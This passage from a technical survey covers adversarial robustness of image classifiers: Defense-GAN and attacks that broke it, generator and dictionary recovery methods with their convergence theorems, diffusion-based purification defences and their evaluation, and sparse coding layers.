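Results were weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Accuracy was 88% against attacks of size 0.1 and 51% against attacks of size 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues note that the larger size makes the clothing hard even for people to recognise, so it is hardly a fair test.

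### How attackers broke Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues also ran attacks that assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, including its random starting codes. They computed gradients by unrolling the search, that is, applying the chain rule through all 200 steps. Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 92% and 99%, which they took as evidence that the search makes gradient attacks difficult.

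Athalye and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, one of those tested, had no limit on perturbation size, yet it caused errors on at most 30% of images. An attacker with no limit can always succeed by submitting a picture of another digit. The attack's failure therefore showed that its gradients were useless and gave little evidence about the defence's robustness.

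Their own first attack looked for misclassified images within the generator's range and had to pass the gradient through the generator only once. It found such an image every time, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no defence. However, errors in Defense-GAN's search often restored the correct label. The second attack used a stand-in for the search and left accuracy at 55%.

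Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed this gap in a later version of their paper. They also attack through the latent code, but they look for one that stays misclassified when the search is slightly off. For a clean image x with label y, the attack chooses z to maximise the average of

L( G(z) + random noise, y ),

while keeping G(z) within a fixed distance of x. The noise imitates the errors of the search, and the average over many draws favours images surrounded by other misclassified images. This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the original settings. The limit was generous. It allowed a perturbation of length 4.0, twice the ℓ2 limit in the MNIST experiments with two dictionaries. Still, it was the limit from the earlier test, in which more than half of the images had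 survived.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken. Jalal and colleagues found the generator more useful for training the classifier. They searched for pairs of latent codes that give similar images but different classifications, and trained the classifier on those images alongside ordinary adversarial examples. Under PGD attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, this raised accuracy on MNIST from the previous best of 91.9% to 96.3%.

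### Classifying by the quality of the fit

Defense-GAN still depends on an ordinary classifier, which can misclassify any image the generator produces. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) removes the classifier and gives the generator a class label as a second input. The method searches for the best latent code separately for each class and picks the class whose image is closest to the input, after a small adjustment that favours likely codes. The two-dictionary method classifies in a similar way.

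If the search were exact, this rule would be guaranteed to resist small enough attacks. Moving an image by a distance η changes its distance from any fixed set of images by at most η, so an attack of length η cannot change the predicted class if the best class fits better than the second best by more than 2η. This guarantee is of little use against the attacks in the paper, which change each pixel by up to 0.3. Over 784 pixels, that can add up to a length of 8.4, nearly the length of a typical MNIST image.

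The method scored 96.1% on MNIST and 77.6% on Fashion-MNIST against one-step attacks transferred from a substitute network, compared with 93.1% and 58.6% for Defense-GAN. Its accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST images was only 84.5%. It also needs 20,000 gradient steps per image, with 200 steps from each of ten starts for each of the ten classes. When Alirezaei and Tasdizen attacked Defense-GAN using a stand-in for its search, its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 26.6%, so the weakness affects clothing images as well as digits.

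### Adding an attack dictionary

Defense-GAN has no term for the perturbation. Whatever the attacker adds must either go into G(z) or remain in the residual, and the search puts as much of it as possible into G(z). Thaker and colleagues give the perturbation a place of its own:

x' ≈ G(z) + Dₐcₐ,

with the same kind of attack dictionary Dₐ and block-sparse coefficients cₐ as before. *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2018) had already combined a generator with a second term, in that case a deviation with few non-zero entries and an ℓ1 penalty. There the deviation restores genuine detail that the generator cannot produce. In the adversarial version, the second term is the part to throw away.

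The method minimises

½‖x' − G(z) − Dₐcₐ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ ‖cₐ[i][j]‖,

where each block cₐ[i][j] again belongs to one class and one attack type. Only cₐ has a penalty, so only cₐ needs a proximal operator. With J(z) for the matrix of derivatives of G at z, and t for the step size, each iteration

- computes the residual r = x' − G(z) − Dₐcₐ,
- takes a gradient step on the latent code, z ← z + t·J(z)ᵀr, and
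- takes a proximal gradient step on the attack coefficients, which adds t·Dₐᵀr to cₐ and then applies block soft thresholding with threshold tλ.

Software never has to build the matrix J(z), because the backpropagation used to train networks computes J(z)ᵀr directly.

The search starts from the latent code that Defense-GAN would return for x', with all the attack coefficients at zero. This gives a good first guess at the image. Later iterations move parts of the perturbation from G(z) into Dₐcₐ.

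A two-pixel example shows the transfer. Let the generator produce uniform images, G(z) = (z, z), and let the attack dictionary have one column, (0, 1). The clean image is (2, 2), and the attacker raises the second pixel by 1, so the defender observes (2, 3). Defense-GAN returns the average brightness, z = 2.5. From there, with t = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the residual is (−0.5, 0.5). Its two entries cancel in the gradient for z, so z does not move. The attack coefficient rises to 0.15, and thresholding lowers it to 0.12. On the next iteration the residual is (−0.5, 0.38), so z falls to 2.464. The iterations converge to z = 2.1 and an attack coefficient of 0.8. This brightness is much closer to 2 than Defense-GAN's 2.5. The remaining error of 0.1 comes from the penalty, which makes the method underestimate the attack.

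After the last iteration, the original network classifies G(z). To identify the attack type, the method picks the type whose block in Dₐcₐ leaves the smallest residual when fitted to the difference between x' and G(z).

### Convergence without the penalty

The objective is not convex, so the usual convergence results for proximal gradient methods do not apply. Thaker and colleagues prove two theorems under weaker conditions, one for λ = 0 and one for the full objective. Both give linear convergence, which means an error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

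For the first theorem, write w for z and cₐ together, f for the data fit, and w\* for a minimiser. The local error bound condition requires

‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w\*‖

at every point the algorithm visits. It rules out flat stretches and false minima along the path, because the gradient may be small only when the minimiser is near. A larger μ means a stronger pull towards the minimiser.

Two more constants bound the curvature of f, whose second derivatives in all directions lie between −ε and ρ. The upper bound ρ restricts the step size, as the Lipschitz constant does for convex problems. The constant ε measures how far f is from being convex, and is 0 if f is convex. By the theorem, the squared distance to w\* shrinks by a constant factor at each step if μ is large enough compared with √(ρε) and the step size is suitable.

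For ρ = 1, μ = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and a step size of 0.75, the theorem's factor is about 0.94, so the squared error halves roughly every 11 steps.

A short calculation shows how the constants work together. A gradient step multiplies the error w − w\* by I − tH, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives between the two points. In a direction with curvature h, the error changes by the factor 1 − th, so it shrinks where the curvature is positive and grows where it is negative. Every curvature between −ε and ρ satisfies (h + ε)(ρ − h) ≥ 0. Combining this with the error bound shows that the squared error changes by a factor of at most

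1 − 2t(μ² − ρε)/(ρ − ε) + t²μ²

for step sizes up to 2/(ρ − ε). The middle term can reduce the error only if μ² is larger than ρε, which explains the comparison between μ and √(ρε). For the values above, this gives 0.82, so the published factor is somewhat cautious.

The constants for an actual generator may be much less favourable. Thaker and colleagues measured μ on toy generators, and one value was 0.013. With ρ = 1 and negligible ε, the best step size in the formula is 1, and the factor becomes 1 − μ² = 0.99983. At this guaranteed rate, halving the squared error takes about 4,000 steps. The algorithm may be much faster in practice, since μ describes the worst point on the path, but the theorem would not explain that speed.

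μ is likely to be small because generators commonly have some latent directions that barely affect the image. Suppose the generator can reproduce the image exactly and there is no attack term. Close to the solution, the gradient is about JᵀJ times the error in z. If moving z in some direction changes the image by only a tenth of the distance moved, J shrinks the error in that direction by a factor of ten and Jᵀ shrinks it by ten again, so μ is at most about 0.01.

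The toy generators also don't satisfy the theorems' assumption that activation functions (the nonlinear operations between a network's layers) are smooth. They use leaky ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

### Convergence with the penalty

The block penalty has corners too, so a small gradient no longer marks a minimum. The second theorem measures progress by the decrease that a proximal gradient step can achieve. Let F be the full objective, F\* its minimum, h the sum of block lengths, and ρ the Lipschitz constant of ∇f. Define

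D(w) = −2ρ · minᵥ [ ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (ρ/2)‖v − w‖² + λh(v) − λh(w) ].

The expression in brackets is the change in the ceiling function from the convex theory when the algorithm moves from w to v. One proximal gradient step of size 1/ρ gives the v that minimizes this expression. Because the ceiling lies on or above F, that step lowers F by at least D(w)/(2ρ). Without a penalty, D(w) is the squared length of the gradient.

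The proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires

D(w) ≥ μ( F(w) − F\* )

along the path. In other words, a point with an objective far above the minimum must allow a large decrease. Each step then removes at least a fraction μ/2ρ of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/2ρ. With ρ = 1 and μ = 0.1, that factor is 0.95. The paper's appendix gives 1 − μ/ρ instead, which would require a condition twice as strong.

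This μ is a different constant from the one in the first theorem, since it relates a possible decrease to a gap in the objective, not a gradient to a distance. The second theorem's conclusion also differs, because it shows that the objective gets close to its minimum but does not by itself show how close z is to any particular latent code.

### Conditions on real generators

No one has proved either condition for a trained generator. Thaker and colleagues assume that both hold along the path the algorithm takes, which nobody can check in advance for a new image. The proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails at a false minimum, where the algorithm can make no further progress although the objective is still above its lowest value. Assuming the condition therefore means assuming that the search never gets stuck at such a point. The experiments with Defense-GAN give reason to doubt this, since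 twenty random starts would probably not have been so much better than one if most paths led to the best code.

Latorre Gómez, Eftekhari and Cevher (2019), in *Fast and Provable ADMM for Learning with Generative Priors*, offer a condition on the generator itself. They require constants ι and κ, both above zero, such that

ι‖z − z'‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − G(z')‖ ≤ κ‖z − z'‖

for all pairs of latent codes. The lower limit means that distant codes cannot give nearly the same image. They prove that networks with smooth, strictly increasing activations and layers that never get narrower have this property for almost all choices of weights, provided that the latent codes come from a bounded region. Their algorithm then converges linearly to a neighbourhood of a solution. However, the proof shows only that ι is above zero. If ι is tiny, the guaranteed rate is as slow as it is for the toy generator.

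Latorre Gómez and colleagues also use a proximal method, which can match its distance measure to the attacker's limit. Defense-GAN minimises an ℓ2 distance even when the attacker works under an ℓ∞ limit. Their algorithm instead keeps a separate image w, requires it to equal the generator's output G(z), and applies the proximal operator of the ℓ∞ distance between w and the adversarial input x'. On 2,000 MNIST images attacked by PGD with a limit of 0.2, this gave a lower classification error than the ℓ2 search and took less computing time. The attacks targeted an ordinary classifier without the recovery step.

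### Minima that are not the clean image

Even perfect convergence does not guarantee that the method recovers the clean image x, because the theorems only concern a minimum of the objective. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker raises both pixels by 1, so the defender observes (3, 3). The generator produces that image exactly with z = 3 and an estimated attack of zero. The data fit and the penalty are then both zero, so this is the global minimum, and the algorithm returns the attacked image.

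Without the penalty, reaching the minimum can do little to identify the clean image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the attack dictionary in the earlier two-dictionary experiments had 6,000 columns. If 784 of those columns are independent, some combination of them equals the difference between x' and any given image. Every latent code is then part of a perfect fit, including codes for the wrong digit. The first theorem could still hold, since the algorithm might converge quickly to one of these fits, but only the starting point would make it more likely to reach the right one.

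The second theorem is the more relevant of the two because the penalty makes some fits better than others. The penalty is lower for explanations with short attack blocks, which helps when the dictionary can reproduce the perturbation and the generator cannot. The two-dictionary paper derived angles between the correct and incorrect blocks that would guarantee the right answer. The generator paper proves more about the algorithm, but it has no matching result for the angle between a generator's range and the attack dictionary, so it proves less about the recovered image.

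### Results on three datasets

Thaker and colleagues compared the new method with their two-dictionary method on attacked images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The accuracies are averages over the attack types.

| Dataset | Accuracy with two dictionaries | Accuracy with a generator | Attack type identified with a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.7% | 66.3% | 49.7% |
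| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 78% | 56% |

The generator makes little difference to accuracy on digits, where combinations of training images already worked well. On clothing and photographs, where the dictionaries nearly fail, the generator raises accuracy by 43 and 61 percentage points respectively. This supports the main argument for the method, that linear combinations of training images describe complex images badly.

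On MNIST, the larger gain is in identifying the attack. The two-dictionary method picked the right attack type for 51.9% of attacked digits, while the generator method did so for 83.7%. A better model of the digit probably leaves a cleaner estimate of the perturbation. The same reasoning would explain the lower figures on the other datasets. When the generator misses a seam in a coat or the texture of fur, that detail stays in the residual, and the method fits it with the attack dictionary as if it were part of an attack.

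It is unclear how much the attack dictionary contributes to accuracy, because the paper does not test Defense-GAN alone on the same attacked images. The algorithm's initial search might account for most of the improvement on clothing and photographs. For the two-dictionary method, the comparison with image blocks alone showed that the attack dictionary clearly helped.

The CIFAR-10 result needs particular caution. It rests on only 100 images, so the 78% accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. The ℓ2 limit was also far below the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. The generator's own errors in rebuilding a photograph are likely to be much larger than such a small perturbation, so the test mainly measures whether the classifier can recognise the generator's version. Almost any method that redraws the image could remove such a slight attack.

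### Clean accuracy and cost

A generator can also damage clean images. With 200 steps and a classifier trained on original images, Defense-GAN classified 97.1% of clean digits correctly but only 83.7% of clean clothing. With 1,600 steps, the figures rose to 99.7% and 91.3%. Training the classifier on the generator's reconstructions instead raised accuracy on clean clothing to 91.5% at 200 steps. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from details that the classifier uses and the reconstruction lacks.

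More steps cannot recover an object that the generator cannot produce. If the training data contained few images of a class, the closest image in the generator's range may belong to another class. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a poorly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and attacked images. An attack dictionary cannot fix this, because the method discards the part of the input that the dictionary represents.

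The search also makes classification slow. Defense-GAN took about 0.7 seconds per MNIST image with 200 steps and ten starts on a 2015 graphics card, while an ordinary classifier needs a single pass through the network. The newer method runs this search first and then its own iterations, each of which multiplies by the attack dictionary twice. Larger images need larger generators and longer dictionary columns, so each step takes more computation at higher resolutions.

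### Attacks within the generator's range

As in the two-dictionary experiments, the attacks target the classifier alone, which favours a dictionary built from attacks on that classifier.

The attacks that broke Defense-GAN suggest that an adaptive attacker could instead find a latent code z' for which G(z') is close to the clean image but misclassified, and submit G(z') itself. Then z' with zero attack coefficients fits the input perfectly and has no penalty, so it is a global minimum of the new objective. The correct explanation, a clean image plus an attack, has a positive penalty, so its objective value is higher. An exact solver would therefore return the misclassified image, regardless of what the dictionary contains or how well the convergence conditions hold.

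The actual algorithm is inexact, and its errors might restore some correct labels, as happened at first with Defense-GAN. But Jalal and colleagues overcame such errors by averaging over random noise, and their attack needs only the generator and the classifier. Thaker and colleagues did not test this attack on their method. The perturbations also need not be very large. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images in the range of an MNIST generator at an average ℓ2 distance of 2.1 from the originals, slightly above the limit of 2 in the two-dictionary experiments.

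## Recovery with diffusion models and other learned image priors

A generator rules out every image it cannot produce, including many real ones. A trained denoiser is a softer prior, because it accepts any image and moves it towards a more plausible one. Most recent recovery methods use diffusion models, which are denoisers trained at many noise levels.

### When a denoiser is a proximal operator

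If the penalty is low for plausible images, applying the proximal operator to a noisy image w denoises it. Plug-and-play methods, which *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes, therefore keep the gradient step on the data fit and replace the proximal operator with a trained denoiser, so they don't need an explicit formula for the penalty.

Two ideal denoisers are exactly proximal operators. One returns the most probable clean image u given the noisy image w. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², it minimises −σ² log p(u) + ½‖u − w‖², where p is the density of clean images, so it is the proximal operator of the penalty −σ² log p, as *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (2025) notes. The other returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced w, weighted by their probability given w. This average has the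 lowest mean squared error, so networks trained on squared error approximate it. *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers* (Pritchard and Parhi, 2025) gives a formula for this second denoiser's penalty, which differs from the first, and proves that the proximal gradient method converges with this denoiser.

The penalty corresponding to the averaging denoiser need not be convex, and when it isn't, the denoiser can enlarge a perturbation. Suppose a pixel is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. For a noisy value w, the averaging denoiser returns tanh(w/σ²) = tanh(4w), which sends −0.1 and 0.1 to −0.38 and 0.38, almost four times as far apart.

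An actual network may match neither ideal. A smooth denoiser is a proximal operator only if it is the gradient of a convex function, which requires its Jacobian to be symmetric. Ordinary training does not enforce this. *Domain Adaptation of Mismatched Proximal Denoiser for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction* (2026) warns that the iteration may then not minimise any explicit objective. Designers can build denoisers that satisfy the condition, or put the denoiser inside an explicit objective and follow the objective's gradient, as the optimisation methods below do.

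### Diffusion models and DiffPure

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise ranging from barely visible to overwhelming. At each noise level σ, its network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images with respect to the pixels. Tweedie's formula, which *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) uses, gives the average clean image for a noisy image y as y + σ² · score(y). The score therefore points from y towards that average. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

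DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, is a sampling-based purification method. It adds noise to the attacked image, which is meant to mask the perturbation, and then runs the denoising process to fill in plausible detail. Optimisation-based purification instead minimises an explicit objective near the input, so it is closer to proximal recovery. Searching over a generator's latent codes is also optimisation, but over a much smaller set of images.

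Diffusion purification has to add enough noise to remove the perturbation without erasing the object. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem behind DiffPure shows only that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows, and does not guarantee that the output belongs to the original class.

The added noise also hides the perturbation less well than its size suggests. One earlier purifier used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 per pixel value. But the noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of the image, so its standard deviation along the perturbation's direction is still only 0.25. The perturbation can be 1.7 long in that direction, or about seven standard deviations, and can survive if the denoiser treats its pattern as part of the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in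 Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restored the original input and more often smoothed perturbations into a consistent direction.

### Why early tests overestimated robustness

An adaptive attack on DiffPure has to differentiate through a long chain of network passes, and standard software keeps every intermediate result in memory until the gradient is finished. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that an ordinary attack on a related purifier, which runs for 1,500 steps, ran out of memory on their graphics card after 150. Earlier evaluators therefore used approximate gradients.

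The 2022 case study by Croce and colleagues had already shown how much this matters. One defence, which took up to 55 gradient steps per image, had a reported robust accuracy of 51.0%. Accuracy fell to 3.7% when they averaged the gradients over the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final one. They also more than halved the reported accuracy of a score-based purifier. Its developers had used the identity stand-in, although ordinary software could have differentiated the defence exactly. Four of the nine defences in the study weakened an already robust classifier, and one of these lowered its accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8%.

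Du and colleagues use gradient checkpointing to get exact gradients. The attack saves only the image after each purification step. On the backward pass, it recomputes one step, takes its derivative, and then moves to the previous step. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps graphics card memory use constant.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which gradient the attack uses. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy against attacks using the identity stand-in and 42.8% against attacks using exact gradients. Its developers had reported 70.6% using a different approximation. On 100 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255, accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier was 22% under exact gradients, compared with the 40.9% originally reported. The accuracy of the purifier with 1,500 steps fell from 54.9% to 6.1%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*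 suggests that the identity stand-in is weak because diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so they don't behave like the identity function.

Randomness affects both the attack and the scoring. Attackers average their gradients over many random draws, usually 20 in these tests. A score based on a single draw is unstable. Three trials on the same 60 images gave DiffPure scores of 48%, 57% and 58%. Du and colleagues therefore purify each attacked image 50 times and average the classifier's outputs.

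Poor scoring can also make a defence look too weak, because an evaluator who stops at the first misclassified random draw counts a chance error as a successful attack. When Du and colleagues rescored the images from an earlier attack on DiffPure, accuracy rose from the published 46.9% to 61.6%. *Keep It Real* (2025) may also understate robustness, because its 14.1% figure counts only images that were never misclassified at any point during a 100-step PGD attack on a diffusion purifier. That attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards. An earlier attempt with approximate gradients had done no better than random noise.

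An attack that stops too soon gives a misleading result, even with exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for web pages that AI agents read. Continuing the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages, with one restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points.

### NAPPure: estimating the image and the perturbation together

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, extend recovery to perturbations that do more than add a small change to each pixel, such as blur, occlusion and distortion. The defender knows the type of perturbation but not its parameters e. For a candidate image u, the method minimises

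E‖D(u + σn) − u‖² + λ₁φ(e) + λ₂‖x' − f(u, e)‖²,

where D is the diffusion model's denoiser, n is Gaussian noise and f applies the perturbation to u. The first term is low if the denoiser can restore u after noise has been added. The second penalises parameters that change the image a lot, and the third is the data fit. These are the three parts of the general recovery problem, with a learned penalty for the image.

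For an ordinary additive perturbation, f(u, e) = u + e and φ(e) = ‖e‖². With u fixed, the best e is x' − u multiplied by λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). Substituting it back leaves the first term plus

λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · ‖x' − u‖².

This problem defines the proximal operator of the learned penalty at x', so estimating e separately adds nothing. Separate estimation does help with other perturbations, such as blurring. A blur can change every pixel substantially, but a 5 × 5 kernel has only 25 parameters, compared with 3,072 for an arbitrary change to a CIFAR-10 image.

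The algorithm starts with u = x' and the parameters that leave an image unchanged. It then runs 500 rounds, each with one gradient step on u and one on e. Each round draws a single noise sample instead of computing the average. For blur and distortion, all the terms are smooth, so the method needs no proximal operator. For an occluding patch, f is not differentiable with respect to the patch's position and size, so a trained network replaces f.

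Nan and colleagues tested 512 images per dataset with the main gradient attack from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could adjust a 5 × 5 blur, fill a 7 × 7 patch at the centre, shift pixels by up to three positions, or add a perturbation of up to 8/255.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | DiffPure | NAPPure | NAPPure, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 20.1% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
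| Patch | 76.4% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Distortion | 14.3% | 23.1% | 48.2% | 25.4% |
| Additive | 35.4% | 79.1% | 82.8% | 76.6% |

The version in the last column combines all four perturbation types and loses most of the advantage on distortion. On traffic signs, where shape matters more, NAPPure averaged 73.9% over the four attacks and DiffPure 47.6%. However, the weights need careful tuning. For distorted traffic signs, accuracy was 57% at the best setting and 6% when λ₁ was 100 times larger.

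These figures are probably too high. Nan and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box, but their stated attack objective includes only the classifier, not the purifier. DiffPure's 79.1% against additive attacks is also far above the 42.8% that Du and colleagues measured with exact gradients, which suggests the gradients through purification were missing or weak. The adversarially trained network is also a poor benchmark, since other such networks reach more than 60% under the same additive limit.

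### PurSAMERE: searching for a flat minimum

Hoang and colleagues use almost the same image penalty as NAPPure, without a model of the perturbation. Their expected reconstruction error is

R(u; σ) = E‖u − D(u + σn)‖² / σ²,

and the method looks for the u that minimises

max R(u + v; σ) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ r, subject to ‖u − x'‖ ≤ ρ.

The radius ρ keeps the result near the input. Errors in the learned score can create narrow false minima, so the inner maximum favours flat minima, where the error stays low all around u.

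For small σ, with s for the score and d for the number of pixel values,

R(u; σ) ≈ d + σ²( ‖s(u)‖² + 2 · tr ∇s(u) ).

The first term in the brackets is zero wherever the density of images is level, whether at a peak, a valley bottom or a saddle point. The second term adds up the curvature of the log-density in every direction. It is negative at a peak and positive at the bottom of a valley, so minimising R favours peaks. A method that only follows the score until it vanishes could stop at a saddle point.

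Hoang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the minimiser approaches a local peak of the model's density as σ shrinks. But this peak may not be the clean image. For example, in a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance, a typical sample lies about 55 units from the peak. The theorem also does not rule out that a peak near x' belongs to the wrong class.

The algorithm works through 232 noise levels, from 50 down to 0.01. At each level it

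- estimates the gradient of R from four noise samples,
- moves a distance of r = 1.5 uphill to approximate the worst nearby point,
- computes the gradient there and uses it for a descent step from the original point, and
- projects the result back into the allowed radius and pixel range.

The last two steps are projected gradient descent. Fixed random seeds, which the attacker knows, make the whole procedure deterministic. Hoang and colleagues also train the classifier on purified images.

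| Radius ρ | Clean accuracy | Attack on classifier alone | Adaptive attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

These results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A larger radius lets the search move further from the perturbation, but it also changes clean images more. With 200 attack steps on 1,000 images, accuracy at radius 3 was still 67.9%.

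Removing the randomness makes the scores repeatable, but the adaptive attack treats the search as the identity function when computing gradients. This is a poor approximation because the search runs for 232 iterations and may move the image a distance of 3, while the attack moved it by at most 1.7. DiffPure was twice as accurate against attacks using this approximation as against attacks using exact gradients.

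The paper's comparison with other purifiers has the same problem. It lists DiffPure at 42.2% and a fine-tuned diffusion purifier at 47.7%, both labeled as results against the identity stand-in. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, list the same two figures in a comparison that they say uses exact gradients. If the figures do come from exact gradients, PurSAMERE was tested against a much weaker attack than the other two purifiers. PurSAMERE's steps are differentiable almost everywhere, so checkpointing should make an exact attack possible, although differentiating the gradient steps requires second derivatives of the score network.

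### Masked reconstruction and stronger noise

AMRM-Pure also searches near the input, but it measures reconstruction error with a network that hides some patches of the image and rebuilds them from the rest. Dou and colleagues found that small perturbations make this reconstruction much worse, because the network starts to draw on unrelated patches. Their defence is essentially a PGD attack that minimises the reconstruction error instead of maximising a loss. It uses the sign of the gradient to update the input and limits the change to each pixel.

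The best version uses a diffusion-based network fine-tuned with a classification loss. Against 200 PGD steps with exact gradients averaged over 20 draws, its accuracy was 62.1% on CIFAR-10 and 36.9% on ImageNet, compared with 50.6% and 32.3% without fine-tuning. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the network under the ℓ∞ limit, so part of the robustness comes from training against attacks rather than from the image prior.

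NADD is a sampling-based method that adds far more noise than DiffPure. The noise has a standard deviation of 16, many times the range of pixel values. To preserve the object, NADD also pulls the image towards a random point at a chosen distance from the input during the early denoising steps. The pull has to stop before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues kept pulling throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the process rebuilt the perturbation.

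The theorem does little to rule this out. It concerns the distance from the input, which is the attacked image. For a 38-step process, it guarantees only a 0.5% chance of ending more than a tiny minimum distance from that image.

NADD needs fewer than 38 steps, which makes exact gradients practical to compute, and takes about one second per ImageNet image. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. But AutoAttack is unreliable here. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD with averaging, and AMRM-Pure scored 75.8% and 62.1%, respectively.

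The adversarially trained networks in NADD's ImageNet comparison are also old, and the best of them scores 39.1%. By 2024, the RobustBench leaderboard listed adversarially trained networks at 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 59.6% on ImageNet, under the standard ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 and 4/255 respectively.

| Defence | Measured by | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | Exact gradients | 42.8% | 22–34% |
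| NADD | Nguyen and colleagues | PGD with averaging | 59.5% | – |
| NADD | Nguyen and colleagues | AutoAttack | 71.1% | 44.2% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | Dou and colleagues | Exact gradients | 62.1% | 36.9% |
| PurSAMERE | Hoang and colleagues | Identity stand-in | 69.1% | – |
| NAPPure | Nan and colleagues | Gradients through purifier unclear | 82.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | RobustBench, 2024 | AutoAttack | 73.7% | 59.6% |

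The leaderboard's best networks lead partly because they are much larger than the classifiers behind these purifiers. With the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, the gap shrinks to 1.3 points: Dou and colleagues list an adversarially trained version at 63.4%, and AMRM-Pure reaches 62.1% against exact gradients. The adversarially trained network used a million extra training images, but it classifies an image in a single pass, whereas AMRM-Pure takes about 30 seconds for a batch of 32.

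## Sparse coding layers inside a classifier

A sparse coding layer needs much less computation than diffusion-based recovery, which runs a large network many times for every image. The layer runs only a few thresholding steps during the classifier's single pass, and training adjusts its dictionary together with the rest of the network. If the number of steps is fixed, software can differentiate through them, so an ordinary PGD attack on the network already includes the recovery in its gradients.

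### An ordinary layer as one thresholding step

Let the columns of D be the building blocks, or atoms, of a dictionary, and let z be a code for the layer's input x. If the code may not contain negative numbers, the layer's problem is to minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) with every zᵢ ≥ 0.

At z = 0 the gradient of the first term is −Dᵀx, so a gradient step of size t leads to tDᵀx. With negative numbers ruled out, soft thresholding subtracts tλ from each entry and sets any negative result to zero. One step from zero therefore gives

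z = max(tDᵀx − tλ, 0).

This is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. An ordinary network layer with weights tDᵀ and bias −tλ computes the same thing. Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, use this equivalence to describe a whole network as a chain of sparse coding problems, each solved very roughly.

Running more steps solves each problem better. Every further step computes

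z ← max( z + tDᵀ(x − Dz) − tλ, 0 ),

where x − Dz is the part of the input that the current code does not explain. An atom that merely resembles the right one responds strongly at first, but loses its support once the right atom has explained the input.

In this example, the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is (1, 0), λ = 0.1 and t = 0.5. The input is the first atom, so a good code should use only that atom.

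| Steps | Weight of the first atom | Weight of the second atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 21 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0 |

An ordinary layer stops after the first row, with both atoms active. The second step barely changes the second atom's weight, which takes 21 steps to reach zero because the two atoms are so similar.

### A sparse coding layer before the classifier

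*Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Sun, Tsai and colleagues, 2018) puts a sparse coding layer between the image and an otherwise standard network. The layer passes on the rebuilt image Dz instead of the code z. Its dictionary D is convolutional, so each atom is a small pattern, here 8 × 8 pixels, that can appear anywhere in the image. The layer computes z using the alternating direction method of multipliers.

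They limited the dictionary to 64 patterns because additional patterns tended to capture fine detail, and such patterns can also rebuild a perturbation. In their tests, more patterns raised accuracy on clean images but lowered it on attacked ones. To describe varied photographs with so few patterns, they divided the training images into clusters and learned a separate dictionary for each.

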